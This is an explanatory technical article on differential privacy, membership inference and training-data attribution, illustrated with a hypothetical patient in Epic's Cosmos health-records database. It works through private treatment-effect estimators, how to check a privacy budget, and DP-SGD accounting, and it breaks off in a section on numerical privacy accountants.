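# Did one person's records shape this model? Differential privacy guarantees, membership tests and training-data attribution

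## What it means for a person's records to shape a model

Hospitals, statistical agencies and technology companies compute estimates and train models from the records of millions of people. Three families of methods address how much one person's records affect the result. Differential privacy (DP) is a property of a computation that limits, in advance, the effect of any single contribution. Membership inference tests use a finished model to infer whether a given record was in its training data. Training-data attribution estimates how a training record changed the model's behaviour.

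Suppose a patient, Alice, goes to a hospital that contributes to Epic Cosmos, a pooled database of de-identified health records run by Epic Systems. Epic says its software is installed in more than 3,700 hospitals. Advocate Health (2026), a US hospital group, announced in February 2026 that it was adopting Cosmos for medical research. A team there could use it to estimate how much a drug shortens hospital stays, and Alice's record could be among those used to calculate the published figure.

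Cosmos also supplies training data. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* describes models trained on the histories of 118 million patients in Cosmos, which holds more than 300 million patient records from 310 health systems. Epic refers readers to that paper for the methods behind Curiosity, its family of models that simulate a patient's future health, and describes the training data as a subset of Cosmos. A later announcement, Epic (2026), describes training on records from more than 300 million patients. A Cosmos patient picked at random has roughly a two in five chance of being in the training data according to the paper's figures, and is nearly certain to be in it according to the announcement's. Predictions drawn from Cosmos are also moving into hospital software, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions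 and workflow automation*.

Epic also states that Curiosity contains no identifiable personal information. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer Alice's question. A model that contains no names can still behave differently because it trained on her record.

### The same procedure, with the record and without it

Alice's record shaped a result if the result would have been different without it. The definition therefore involves two runs of the same procedure, one on a dataset that contains her record and one on the same dataset without it.

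The effect of Alice's record on a plain average is the difference between the average with her record and the average without it. But a neural network starts from random weights and is trained on the records in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats training as drawing one sample from a dataset-dependent distribution over possible models. This distribution is P when Alice's record is in the data and Q when it is not. The hospital's model is a single draw from P or Q.

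The effect of the record is now a difference between P and Q, and there are several ways to measure it. In a small regression problem, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a training point whose removal shifted the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary far more from run to run. An analyst who compared only the averages would have ranked a different point as the most influential.

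A further difficulty, which *MAGIC* (2025) points out, is that attribution methods usually predict how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how the particular model already in use would have behaved with different data. *MAGIC* addresses this by holding the randomness of training fixed, so that only the data differ between the original run and the comparison run.

### Differential privacy as a limit on the gap between P and Q

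Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set E of possible results,

$$P(E) \le e^{\varepsilon}\, Q(E) + \delta .$$

Two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one unit, such as one person's record. Dong and colleagues take "differ" to mean that the record is replaced with another, while other authors delete it or blank it out. The inequality must also hold with P and Q exchanged. The parameter ε limits the factor by which the probability of any result may rise or fall, and δ is a small additive allowance on top. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure DP or ε-DP. When both are zero, P and Q are identical and the record has no effect.

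The data are held fixed, so the probabilities here come only from randomness in the procedure. A useful private procedure therefore has to add randomness. In an example from Dong and colleagues, an analyst publishes a group's average cholesterol level plus enough random noise to mask any one person's level, but not so much that the average is no longer informative.

The definition can also be read as a limit on detection. Imagine an observer who sees the result and applies a test that either flags Alice as a member of the dataset or does not. The false positive rate is the probability of a flag when her record is absent, Q(flag). The true positive rate is the probability of a flag when it is present, P(flag), and the miss rate is one minus that. Flagging less often lowers the false positive rate at the price of more misses. The trade-off curve gives the lowest miss rate that any test can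 reach at each false positive rate α:

$$T(\alpha) = \min\{\,1 - P(\text{flag}) \;:\; Q(\text{flag}) \le \alpha \,\}.$$

If P and Q are identical, no test improves on random guessing and T(α) = 1 − α. The more P and Q differ, the closer T(α) gets to zero. (ε, δ)-DP guarantees that a test with false positive rate α has a true positive rate of at most e^ε α + δ.

Dong and colleagues use the curve to define a version with a single parameter. A procedure satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy, or μ-GDP, if for all neighbouring datasets

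$$T(\alpha) \ge G_\mu(\alpha) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \mu\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. The right-hand side is the trade-off curve for a textbook problem: given one draw, decide which of two unit-variance normal curves it came from, when their means lie μ apart. Finding out whether Alice is in the data must be at least that hard. At μ = 1, a test that wrongly flags 5% of non-members misses at least 74% of members. Dong and colleagues regard μ = 0.5 as reasonably private and μ = 1 as borderline; from about 6 upwards the guarantee is close to empty. Some papers write ζ in place of μ.

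The two forms convert exactly. A procedure is μ-GDP if and only if it is (ε, δ)-DP for every ε ≥ 0 with

$$\delta = \Phi(\mu/2 - t) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2 - t), \qquad \text{where } t = \varepsilon/\mu .$$

For μ = 1 this gives δ ≈ 0.127 at ε = 1 and δ ≈ 0.00005 at ε = 4. Both pairs describe the same procedure, so readers can learn very little from an ε quoted without its δ.

The strength of a privacy guarantee depends heavily on what the designer counts as one unit. Dong and colleagues prove that a μ-GDP guarantee for one unit weakens to kμ for a group of k units. Cosmos holds 16.3 billion encounters, about 54 per patient. A hypothetical model trained on Cosmos with a μ of 0.1 per encounter would seem to offer excellent privacy, but its guarantee for the average patient would be only μ = 5.4, which is almost no protection.

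### Membership, memorisation and influence

DP bounds the gap between P and Q for everybody. Three other concepts describe the gap for one actual record. *Membership* is whether the record was in the training data, and a membership test is an attempt to infer this by judging whether the model came from P or Q. *Memorisation* is the record's effect on the model's output for that same record. It is usually defined as the probability that the model labels the record correctly after training on it, minus that probability after training without it. *Influence* is the record's effect on any output of interest, such as the risk the model predicts for another patient.

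Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023) show in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning* that influence, memorisation and membership leakage are all distances between a model's output distributions with and without the record. Influence and memorisation compare the averages of the two distributions, while membership leakage depends on the whole distributions, since a test can exploit any difference in shape. On their account, differential privacy takes the largest such distance over all possible datasets, so it cannot by itself identify which records in a given dataset are exposed.

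### The effect of the drug and the effect of the record

The published estimate in Alice's case brings in a second counterfactual, and it is easy to mistake it for the first. In the potential-outcomes framework, which Lebeda, Even and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agnostic Differentially Private Causal Inference*, use for patient data, each patient has two possible outcomes: Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it. The average treatment effect is the mean difference,

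$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,Y(1) - Y(0)\,].$$

Only one of a patient's two possible outcomes happens. The table gives invented figures for six patients, with outcomes measured in days spent in hospital over the following year. Bold marks the outcome that happened and that the hospital therefore has on record.

| Patient | Condition | Took the drug | Days with drug, Y(1) | Days without drug, Y(0) | Effect of drug |
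|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | severe | yes | **8** | 12 | −4 |
| Ben | severe | yes | **10** | 14 | −4 |
| Carla | severe | no | 9 | **13** | −4 |
| Dev | mild | yes | **2** | 4 | −2 |
| Ewa | mild | no | 3 | **5** | −2 |
| Femi | mild | no | 1 | **3** | −2 |

The drug's true average effect is −3 days. An analyst who has only the bold figures and compares treated with untreated patients gets averages of 6.7 and 7 days, and concludes that the drug hardly works. This comparison is misleading because doctors gave the drug mostly to severely ill patients. Comparing patients of the same severity gives effects of −4 days for severe cases and −2 days for mild ones, which average to the correct −3.

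Lebeda and colleagues list the assumptions that justify this step. The recorded outcome must be the patient's potential outcome under the treatment actually received. Among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to the potential outcomes. Every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving the drug and some chance of not receiving it. With hospital records, the second assumption is usually the least likely to hold, because doctors may prescribe for reasons they never record.

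If we delete Alice's row and repeat the calculation, only Ben and Carla remain among the severe cases, and the difference there is −3 days. The difference among the mild cases is still −2 days. Weighted by two severe and three mild patients, the estimate is −2.4 days.

The drug changed Alice's year by −4 days, and her record changed the published estimate by −0.6 of a day. Nobody can observe the drug's effect on Alice, since she cannot both take the drug and go without it. But anyone who holds the data can calculate her record's effect on the estimate by running the formula again. DP restricts only the record's effect. A drug can have a large effect on a patient whose record barely changes the estimate, and the reverse is also possible.

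Retraining a large model to measure one record's effect is too expensive, and an outsider cannot do it at all, so in practice the effect is about as hidden as that of a drug. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) therefore models inclusion in training as the treatment. Lebeda and colleagues concede that releasing a single effect estimate is unlikely to expose anyone. They worry that the risk accumulates, because researchers reuse resources such as UK Biobank and the hospital database MIMIC across thousands of studies with overlapping patients.

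### Causation without a limit on association

If a study is differentially private, an observer reaches nearly the same conclusions whether or not it used Alice's data. The observer can still learn something about her, as Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) show in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. Suppose a clinical study finds a link between smoking and lung disease, and an insurer that knew nothing of the link raises its premiums for smokers. If Alice smokes, she pays more, and she would have paid more even if she had never joined the study.

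*Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (Tschantz, Sen and Datta, 2017) turns this observation into a theorem. In its example, Ada and her son Byron are thinking of joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. People often describe differential privacy as a promise that changing one person's data changes the result only slightly, but whether that description is accurate depends on what "changing" means.

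Suppose it means *observing* a different value. Learning that Ada's entry is positive makes it more likely that Byron's is positive too, so the expected result moves on account of both entries, and ε does not cap the total. Suppose instead that it means *setting* a different value, as an experimenter would. Overwriting Ada's entry leaves Byron's as it was, and the result moves only by what one entry can do. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where do(·) marks a value set by intervention, D_i is person i's entry and O the output, the condition reads

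$$\Pr[O=o \mid \mathrm{do}(D_i=d)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[O=o \mid \mathrm{do}(D_i=d')].$$

Tschantz and colleagues prove that ε-DP is equivalent to this condition holding for every person, every pair of values and every population. Epidemiologists call the ratio of the two probabilities a relative risk, and under ε-DP it is at most e^ε. If ordinary conditioning replaces the intervention, DP no longer implies the inequality, unless the entries are independent of one another or the observer already knows all the other entries.

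That result goes a long way towards settling an old dispute in the literature over whether DP implicitly assumes independent records. The two sides agreed on the mathematics but wanted different guarantees. One wanted to limit what an observer can infer, which requires that assumption, while the other wanted to limit what a contribution can cause, which doesn't. The second reading has the better claim to be the original. In the 2006 paper that introduced the term, Cynthia Dwork conceded that a bad disclosure may still occur but added that "it will not be the presence of her data that causes it". Work on the first reading continues. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) reviews several bounds on how far an adversary's beliefs can move, including some for an adversary who knows every record but one.

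The causal reading also has a limit, because the intervention changes a person's entry but not the fact it records. If an experimenter could change Ada's genes, the change would reach the survey through both her entry and her son's, and the effect could be twice that of changing her entry alone. The same problem arises in hospital records. A mother's diagnosis may well appear as family history in her son's chart, and deleting her record leaves his untouched. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a similar case from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, in which Bob joins a social network and introduces two people who then connect with each other. Removing Bob's own entries does not remove that link. Whether the link counts as Bob's data is not a mathematical question, so whoever defines the unit has to decide it.

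Limiting the effect of each person's records on a model also does little to protect people from the model's collective effects. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a neural network that other researchers trained to predict sexual orientation from photographs of faces. If those researchers had trained it with DP, each participant would have known that their own photograph made little difference to the model. But anyone could still have applied the model to a photograph of somebody who never took part. A worried person could not have protected themselves by refusing to participate, and would have had to persuade other people to refuse.

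If Curiosity correctly predicts Alice's next admission, that is no evidence that it trained on her record, because it may have learned the pattern from patients like her. For the same reason, a proof that the training was differentially private would be no evidence that the model cannot reveal her condition.

DP, membership tests and attribution each deal with a different aspect of a record's effect. DP bounds how large the effect could be for anyone who might be in the data. This bound is set before training begins and holds for every pair of neighbouring datasets. A membership test is used to infer whether a particular record was used, by judging whether the one model that exists more likely came from P or Q. Attribution estimates what the record changed, measured as the difference between P and Q in some output of interest, such as the risk that the model assigns to a particular patient.

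## Computing the privacy budget of a treatment-effect estimate

A hospital that publishes a drug's average effect under differential privacy must add noise, and the privacy budget determines how much. Deleting Alice's row from the six-patient table changed the estimate by 0.6 days. Noise scaled to that figure would be too small, because another patient's row, or the same row in another dataset, could change the estimate more. The analyst needs the *sensitivity* of the estimate, which is the largest change that replacing one record could cause in any dataset. If the sensitivity is Δ, adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation Δ/μ to the estimate gives μ-GDP.

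Finding Δ is the difficult part. Lebeda and colleagues derive it for three standard treatment-effect estimators, and their method lets the analyst use almost any statistical or machine-learning model in the intermediate steps.

### Three ways to score a patient

Write X for a patient's recorded characteristics, A for the treatment (1 if the patient took the drug, 0 if not) and Y for the outcome. The estimators rely on two kinds of fitted model. The outcome models m̂₁(x) and m̂₀(x) predict the outcome of a patient with characteristics x, with and without the drug. The propensity model ê(x) predicts the probability that such a patient takes the drug. Each estimator gives every patient i a score Γᵢ, and the estimated effect is the average score:

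$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{G-formula:}\quad \Gamma_i &= \hat m_1(X_i)-\hat m_0(X_i)\\[4pt]
\text{IPW:}\quad \Gamma_i &= \frac{A_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\,Y_i-\frac{1-A_i}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\,Y_i\\[4pt]
\text{AIPW:}\quad \Gamma_i &= \hat m_1(X_i)-\hat m_0(X_i)+\frac{A_i}{\hat e(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m_1(X_i)\big)-\frac{1-A_i}{1-\hat e(X_i)}\big(Y_i-\hat m_0(X_i)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The G-formula uses only the outcome models. Inverse propensity weighting (IPW) doesn't use them and instead gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual for people like them. Augmented IPW (AIPW) starts from the G-formula and uses each patient's actual outcome to correct the prediction. Statisticians like AIPW because, in large samples, it gives the right answer if either the outcome models or the propensity model is correct.

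In the six-patient table, two of the three severe patients took the drug, so their propensity is 2/3, and for the mild patients it is 1/3. Using simple averages as outcome models gives these scores, in days:

| Patient | G-formula | IPW | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | −4 | 12 | −5.5 |
| Ben | −4 | 15 | −2.5 |
| Carla | −4 | −39 | −4 |
| Dev | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Ewa | −2 | −7.5 | −3.5 |
| Femi | −2 | −4.5 | −0.5 |
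| **Average** | **−3** | **−3** | **−3** |

All three give the correct −3 days, but the IPW scores are far more spread out. Carla is the only severe patient who went without the drug, so IPW multiplies her 13 days by three, to 39, to represent all three severe patients. An estimator that can depend this heavily on one record needs a lot of noise to hide that record.

### Splitting the data to limit one record's effect

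A record affects the estimate through its own score and through the models it helps to fit, which score the other patients. The first effect shrinks as the number of patients grows, but the second need not, because a flexible model can in principle change completely when one training record changes. The sensitivity of the estimate would then be as large for a million patients as for a hundred.

Lebeda and colleagues get round this by splitting the data:

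1. Divide the n patients into K groups, called folds.
2. Fit ordinary, non-private models on each fold separately.
3. For each patient, average the predictions of the K − 1 models from the other folds. For propensities, average the inverses, because the scores use inverses.
4. Compute every patient's score from these averaged predictions, and average the scores.
5. Add Gaussian noise to the result.

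If outcomes and predicted outcomes lie between −B and B, any G-formula score lies between −2B and 2B. Replacing Alice's record changes her own score by at most 4B, which moves the average by at most 4B/n. The models from her fold may change arbitrarily, but they supply only one of the K − 1 predictions used to score each patient in another fold, so that patient's score changes by at most 4B/(K − 1). The other patients in her fold keep their scores, because no model from their own fold scores them. The sensitivity is therefore at most 4B(1/n + 1/(K − 1)).

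The other two estimators lead to the same expression with a different constant, so one formula gives the variance of the noise for all three:

$$\sigma^2=\frac{C}{\mu^2}\left(\frac1n+\frac1{K-1}\right)^2,$$

where C is 16B² for the G-formula, 4B²W² for IPW and 16B²(1 + W)² for AIPW. W is the largest weight that a patient can receive. Analysts limit it by *clipping*: a lower limit of 0.05, for example, means treating every propensity below 0.05 as 0.05 and every one above 0.95 as 0.95, so that W = 1/0.05 = 20.

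With 10,000 patients, 100 folds, outcomes between −1 and 1, and μ = 1, the term in brackets is 0.0001 + 0.0101 = 0.0102, and the standard deviation of the noise is as follows.

| Propensities clipped at | W | G-formula | IPW | AIPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.04 | 2.04 | 4.12 |

If the outcome is days in hospital, capped at 20 and rescaled to run from −1 to 1, one unit is ten days. With clipping at 0.05, the G-formula carries noise of about 0.4 of a day and AIPW about 8.6 days. A drug that shortens stays by three days would show up clearly in the first estimate and vanish in the second. (For IPW the published constant is generous. The lemma in the paper's appendix supports about half as much noise, 0.21 instead of 0.41.)

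The last row of the table shows why poor overlap requires so much noise. Overlap is poor when some kinds of patient almost always, or almost never, receive the drug. A patient who had a 1% chance of treatment and received it may get a weight of 100, and the noise has to be large enough to hide such a patient even if the dataset contains none. Clipping harder reduces the noise but biases the estimate, because it gives the rarest cases too little weight. The G-formula avoids the problem because it never divides by a propensity, but it depends completely on the outcome models being right.

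About 99% of the noise comes from the 1/(K − 1) term, which accounts for the possibility that one record changes a whole fold's models. More folds would reduce this noise, but each model would be trained on fewer patients. In a test with 20,000 simulated patients and no added noise, Lebeda and colleagues found that the G-formula with linear regression performed well until K reached 400, which left 50 patients per fold. IPW deteriorated at a much smaller K.

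They also show that if K grows like the square root of n, the variance due to privacy stays of the same order as ordinary sampling variance, though the constant factor between them can still be large. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.5 and half the patients take the drug, the sampling error of a simple comparison of 10,000 patients is about 0.01, a quarter of the privacy noise. With a million patients and 1,000 folds, both shrink tenfold, so the ratio stays the same.

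### Every further number costs more

An estimate is of little use without a margin of error, which also needs privacy protection because it is computed from the same records. Lebeda and colleagues therefore release a noisy variance as well. Under Gaussian DP, a release at μ₁ and another at μ₂ together satisfy √(μ₁² + μ₂²)-GDP, so a budget of 1 for the estimate and 0.5 for its variance gives a total of about 1.12. If the analyst instead publishes the two ends of a bootstrap interval (computed by refitting the models on resampled data), each end is a separate noisy release, and the total is √2 times the budget for each end.

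The same rule applies to a database that many teams use. A hundred estimates at μ = 1 combine to μ = 10, well past the point where the guarantee offers almost no protection. To keep the total at 1, each estimate could use only μ = 0.1, and the G-formula's noise in the example would rise from 0.4 of a day to 4 days. The simple rule for pure ε-DP is stricter, because the epsilons add up directly.

Combining several hospitals' published differentially private estimates in a meta-analysis uses no further privacy budget, provided that the weights come only from published figures. But a patient who appears in two hospitals' data incurs privacy loss from both releases.

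### Simulated patients

Lebeda and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated data at 1.5-GDP, equivalent to (7.05, 10⁻⁵)-DP. One simulation had 5,000 patients, a true effect of 0.1 and very poor overlap, with propensities as low as 0.004. With clipping at 0.0035, every IPW-based estimate varied greatly because the added noise was so large. For their own IPW estimator, the noise formula gives a standard deviation of about 2, twenty times the effect. Clipping at 0.05 or 0.2 reduced the variance but biased plain IPW, while AIPW stayed unbiased. The G-formula's noise was about 0.014.

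In another simulation, with 250,000 patients, treatment and outcome followed branching rules that a linear model can't represent. Earlier private methods that assume a logistic propensity model were badly biased, but estimators using decision trees were not. When the logistic model was correct and overlap was good, the earlier methods did well and the G-formula roughly matched them. The case for the fold method is therefore strongest when the analyst has many records and doesn't trust a simple model.

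### Protecting the fitted models instead

Earlier methods add noise to the fitted model. *Privacy-Preserving Causal Inference via Inverse Probability Weighting* (Lee, Gresele and colleagues, 2019) splits the data in two. It fits a logistic propensity model on one part and adds Gaussian noise to the coefficients. It then uses the noisy model to compute an IPW estimate on the other part, and adds noise to that estimate. Each patient is in only one part, so the privacy budgets of the two steps don't add up.

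Once the propensity model is private, a record can affect the final step only through its own score. With outcomes between −1 and 1, clipping at 0.05 and 10,000 patients in that step, the sensitivity is 2W/n = 0.004, about a hundred times less than for IPW in the fold method. However, making the model private adds noise to its coefficients, and the weights depend exponentially on those coefficients, so a modest error can produce an enormous weight. On a semi-synthetic dataset about infant health, the ordinary estimate averaged 4.80. Lee and colleagues' private estimates averaged 5.40 at ε = 0.99, 32 at ε = 0.4 and −237,477 at ε = 0.2. Even at ε = 0.99, 23% of the private estimates had the wrong sign.

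Ohnishi and Awan also use a logistic model but choose its coefficients so that treated and untreated patients have similar characteristics after weighting. Lebeda and colleagues say this can reduce the earlier method's bias, but that the computation becomes intractable with more than a few characteristics.

In the newest work in this line, *Differentially Private Average Treatment Effect Estimation by Propensity Score Blocking*, Stewardson, White and Groce (2026) split the budget between the two steps instead of splitting the data. Using all records twice, at half the budget each time, requires the same noise as using each half of the records once at the full budget, and both steps benefit from the larger sample. Their second algorithm sorts patients into a few blocks by private propensity score, adds noise to the number of patients and the sum of outcomes in each block, and compares treated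 with untreated patients within blocks. One patient can affect at most two of these counts and two of these sums, so little noise is needed. In simulations, the algorithm's error was on average 63% below that of Lee and colleagues' method at ε = 0.25, and 75% below at ε = 1.

On real data, sample size mattered most. Stewardson and colleagues used records from a US job-training programme and treated the non-private estimate as the true effect. With 2,675 people and ε = 1, the blocking method had a typical error of $1,750 for an effect of $2,240. With 313 people, the error was $18,930 for an effect of $3,870.

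They also report much larger errors for Lebeda and colleagues' method, but this comparison is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because it used AIPW, the noisiest of the three estimators. It also set ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, which corresponds to a μ of only about 0.24. With propensities clipped at 0.1, the G-formula would have needed one eleventh as much noise.

*Differentially Private Estimation of Weighted Average Treatment Effects for Binary Outcomes* (Guha and Reiter, 2024) uses a simpler method, which computes a complete estimate in each of M separate groups, averages the M results and adds noise. With yes-or-no outcomes, every estimate lies between −1 and 1, so one record can change one group's estimate by at most 2 and the average by at most 2/M. This bound holds for any propensity model, and the method also yields confidence intervals. Its weakness is that each estimate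 uses only one small group, whereas the fold method pools predictions across folds. When Lebeda and colleagues compared the two ways of splitting, using the G-formula and no noise, pooling was more accurate and remained stable at larger K.

*PrivATE* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) matches each patient with similar patients who had the opposite treatment, and limits how often any one patient can serve as a match. It offers two levels of protection. *Label-level* protection covers only the outcome, which suits an evaluation of schools where test scores are secret and everything else is public. At this level, the method had relative errors below 0.2 on several datasets at ε = 0.5. Label-level protection would be inadequate for Alice because it doesn't protect her diagnosis, the fact that she took the drug, or her presence in the study.

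*Sample-level* protection covers the whole record and divides the budget among four steps: 5% for the propensity model's coefficients, 5% for the patients' propensity scores, 70% for the treatment labels and 20% for the summed outcomes. At a total budget of ε = 1, the propensity scores, which lie between 0 and 1, receive noise of scale 1/0.05 = 20. Matching on such noisy scores is close to matching at random and can do little to remove confounding. The treatment-label step keeps each patient's true label with probability 0.67 and flips it otherwise. If half the patients are treated, this alone shrinks the expected difference between the groups to about a third of its true size, and no later step corrects for it. Yuan and colleagues report relative errors below 1 at this budget, lower than those of competing methods, but always estimating zero effect would give a relative error of exactly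 1.

### The guarantee covers only the published number

The fold method works with any model because the models are never released outside the team. In the worked example, the hospital has a hundred sets of ordinary models, each fitted to a hundred patients. A colleague might later build one of the outcome models into a tool that predicts how long a patient will stay. The published treatment effect would still satisfy 1-GDP, but the tool would have no privacy guarantee, however much noise was added to the published estimate.

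Lee and colleagues point out that someone who has an ordinary fitted propensity model and every record but one can infer the missing patient's characteristics. The same problem affects a study's by-products, such as individual scores, propensity histograms and tables comparing the treated and untreated groups, because they come straight from the records. Journal reviewers often ask for these, and each one needs its own noise and its own share of the budget.

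A hospital that wants to use a model as well as publish an estimate should therefore train the model with differential privacy from the start. In the designs of Lee and colleagues and of Stewardson and colleagues, the noisy propensity model is differentially private, so the hospital can apply it to new patients without using more of the privacy budget. Applying it to the patients in the study uses their records a second time, so PrivATE adds noise to the scores as well as to the coefficients.

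Predicting the drug's effect for each kind of patient is harder because the output is a function instead of one number. Yuan and colleagues mention two private methods. One, by Niu and colleagues, builds its estimates from a private version of an interpretable machine-learning model. The other, by Schröder and colleagues, uses a construction in which small errors in the propensity and outcome models have little effect on the result. Lebeda and colleagues leave private estimation of such effects to future work. If the deployed model is a neural network, its budget requires a separate calculation.

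### Checking a claimed budget

Lebeda and colleagues' analysis of Alzheimer's patients is a good case for practising a review because they describe how they prepared the data in unusual detail. They combined two research databases and selected 3,215 patients with mild cognitive impairment, 712 of whom took cholinesterase inhibitors, a common class of dementia drug. The outcome was the change over one year in a 30-point cognitive test. At μ = 1 and K = 32, the private intervals were wider than the ordinary ones but still excluded zero, and they indicated better outcomes for patients who had not taken the drug. Doctors may well have prescribed it to people who were already declining faster, and adding noise for privacy does not correct for that.

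A reviewer would first check the bounds. The analysis assumes outcomes span nine points, so B = 4.5 and the formula gives noise of about 0.6 points for a single G-formula estimate. But a score on this test can in principle change by up to 30 points in either direction. With B = 30, the noise would be 3.9 points, probably too much to detect any realistic effect. The nine-point range is legitimate if the analyst fixes it beforehand and clips outcomes that fall outside it. If the analyst derives it from the data, one patient with an unusual decline can change B, and the proof no longer holds. The paper states the range but not how the team chose it.

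The code also has to enforce the bounds. Lee and colleagues' proof assumes that each patient's vector of characteristics has length at most one. If that held for the infant-health data, the noise in the exponent at ε = 0.2 would have a standard deviation of about 1, which could hardly produce an average of −237,477. A reviewer would want to know whether the program scaled the vectors to meet this limit.

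A privacy guarantee may not cover steps taken before the private procedure began. In the Alzheimer's study, the team filled in missing values using the whole dataset, and they state that the guarantee starts from the completed dataset. They note that filling in values separately within each fold would avoid the problem. They also excluded patients with extreme propensities and used the median delay before treatment among treated patients to set untreated patients' starting dates. In both of these steps, one person's record can change whether or how other people enter the analysis, and the sensitivity calculation doesn't account for this.

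The reviewer should then count the releases. The study reports two private analyses of the same patients, one with the G-formula and one with causal forests (a machine-learning method that estimates effects directly). If each satisfies 1-GDP, the pair satisfies 1.41-GDP. The study also prints the non-private results for comparison. This is normal in a methods paper, but a hospital that did the same would lose the privacy guarantee for those patients.

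Analysis choices that depend on the records also count toward the privacy budget. Lebeda and colleagues sensibly left out IPW and AIPW because the overlap in this dataset was so poor that the private intervals became unstable, but that decision depended on the records. An analyst who runs three private estimators at μ = 1 and publishes the best-looking one should report a budget of √3, or 1.73. If the analyst instead chooses by looking at the raw data, they can't state a budget. The same applies to the number of folds, the clipping limit and any other setting. Stewardson and colleagues chose most of their settings on simulated data, so those choices used none of the privacy budget for the job-training records. Yuan and colleagues set the constants in their matching limit by comparing errors on the benchmark datasets. A hospital can reuse those constants without using any of its budget, but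 repeating the search on its own patients' records would use some.

The same ε can mean different things in different papers. Lebeda and colleagues and Stewardson and colleagues define neighbouring datasets by *replacing* a record, while Yuan and colleagues define them by *adding or removing* one. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a guarantee of ε = 1 under the add-or-remove definition may be only ε = 2 under the replacement definition. The way to measure a record's effect also depends on the type of noise. Lee and colleagues limit the change in a propensity model's coefficients by its ordinary (Euclidean) length, which is the right measure for Gaussian noise. Independent Laplace noise, which gives pure ε-DP, requires a limit on the sum of the absolute changes, and with d coefficients that sum can be up to √d times the Euclidean length. Stewardson and colleagues describe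 adding Laplace noise scaled to the Euclidean limit. If their program draws it independently for each of four coefficients, the true ε of that step could be up to twice the stated one.

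## Computing the budget of a trained model and checking whom it covers

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training repeats the same step many thousands of times. The program takes a batch of records, computes a gradient for each one (the direction in which the model's parameters should move to reduce the error on that record), and moves the parameters along the average gradient. DP-SGD limits how far any one record can move the parameters in each step and adds noise to hide that record's effect.

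### One step of training

Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, set out the algorithm, whose steps are these:

1. Draw a random batch. Under *Poisson sampling*, each record enters the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each record in the batch separately.
3. Clip the gradients: shorten any that is longer than a fixed limit C to length C, without changing its direction.
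4. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by the target batch size b and update the parameters.

Written as a formula, the noisy gradient in step t is

$$\tilde g_t=\frac1b\Big(\sum_{i\in B_t} g_i\,\min\{1,\,C/\lVert g_i\rVert\}+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Big),$$

where B_t is the batch, g_i is the gradient of record i, and σ is the *noise multiplier*.

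Suppose C = 1 and Alice's record produces the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5. Clipping shortens it to (0.6, 0.8). If we blank out her record, it contributes (0, 0) instead. Clipping limits every gradient to length C, so the sum changes by at most C whatever her record contains, and a step that uses her record satisfies 1/σ-GDP.

The noise multiplier σ, like ε, depends on the definition of neighbouring datasets. Replacing a record can change the sum by 2C, and Dong and colleagues scale the noise to 2C, so σ = 1 in their paper means twice as much noise as σ = 1 in Chua and colleagues' version.

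### From one step to a total

In a run of 1,000 steps with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, a record that took part in every step would have a total μ of √1,000, or about 32, because Gaussian budgets combine as the root of the summed squares. But Alice's record takes part in only about ten steps. If the program went through the data in a fixed order, an observer could know which ten, and the total would be √10, or about 3.2.

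Poisson sampling hides which steps used her record. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) shows that many such steps together behave approximately like a single Gaussian release, with

$$\mu\approx q\sqrt{T\,(e^{1/\sigma^2}-1)},$$

where T is the number of steps. For this run the formula gives 0.01 × √(1,000 × 1.718), or about 0.41. The secrecy of the batches has reduced μ almost eightfold. The formula also shows why trainers can't cut the noise very far. Halving σ to 0.5 raises μ to 2.3, because the noise multiplier sits inside an exponential.

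This calculation assumes an observer who sees the noisy gradient of every step. Most people see only the finished model, but Chua and colleagues cite a result by Annamalai showing that, for Poisson sampling, the guarantee against them is in general no better without further assumptions about the model's loss function.

### Why real releases use numerical accountants

The formula comes from a central limit theorem. *Sharp Composition Bounds for Gaussian Differential Privacy via Edgeworth Expansion* (2020) states that it becomes exact as the number of steps T grows while q√T approaches a positive constant. A real run has a fixed q and T, so the formula is approximate, and it doesn't give the size of its error.

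An *accountant* is a program that computes the budget numerically. In the worst case, one step of DP-SGD gives the observer a single number. Without Alice's record, that number comes from a normal curve Q centred on 0 with standard deviation σ. With her record, it comes from a mixture P: with probability 1 − q the same curve, and with probability q one centred on 1. The *privacy loss* of an outcome is ln(P/Q), the logarithm of how much more likely the outcome is with her record than without it. Losses from successive steps add up, so the accountant works out the probability distribution of their sum, L, and reads off

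$$\delta(\varepsilon)=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\,1-e^{\varepsilon-L})\big].$$

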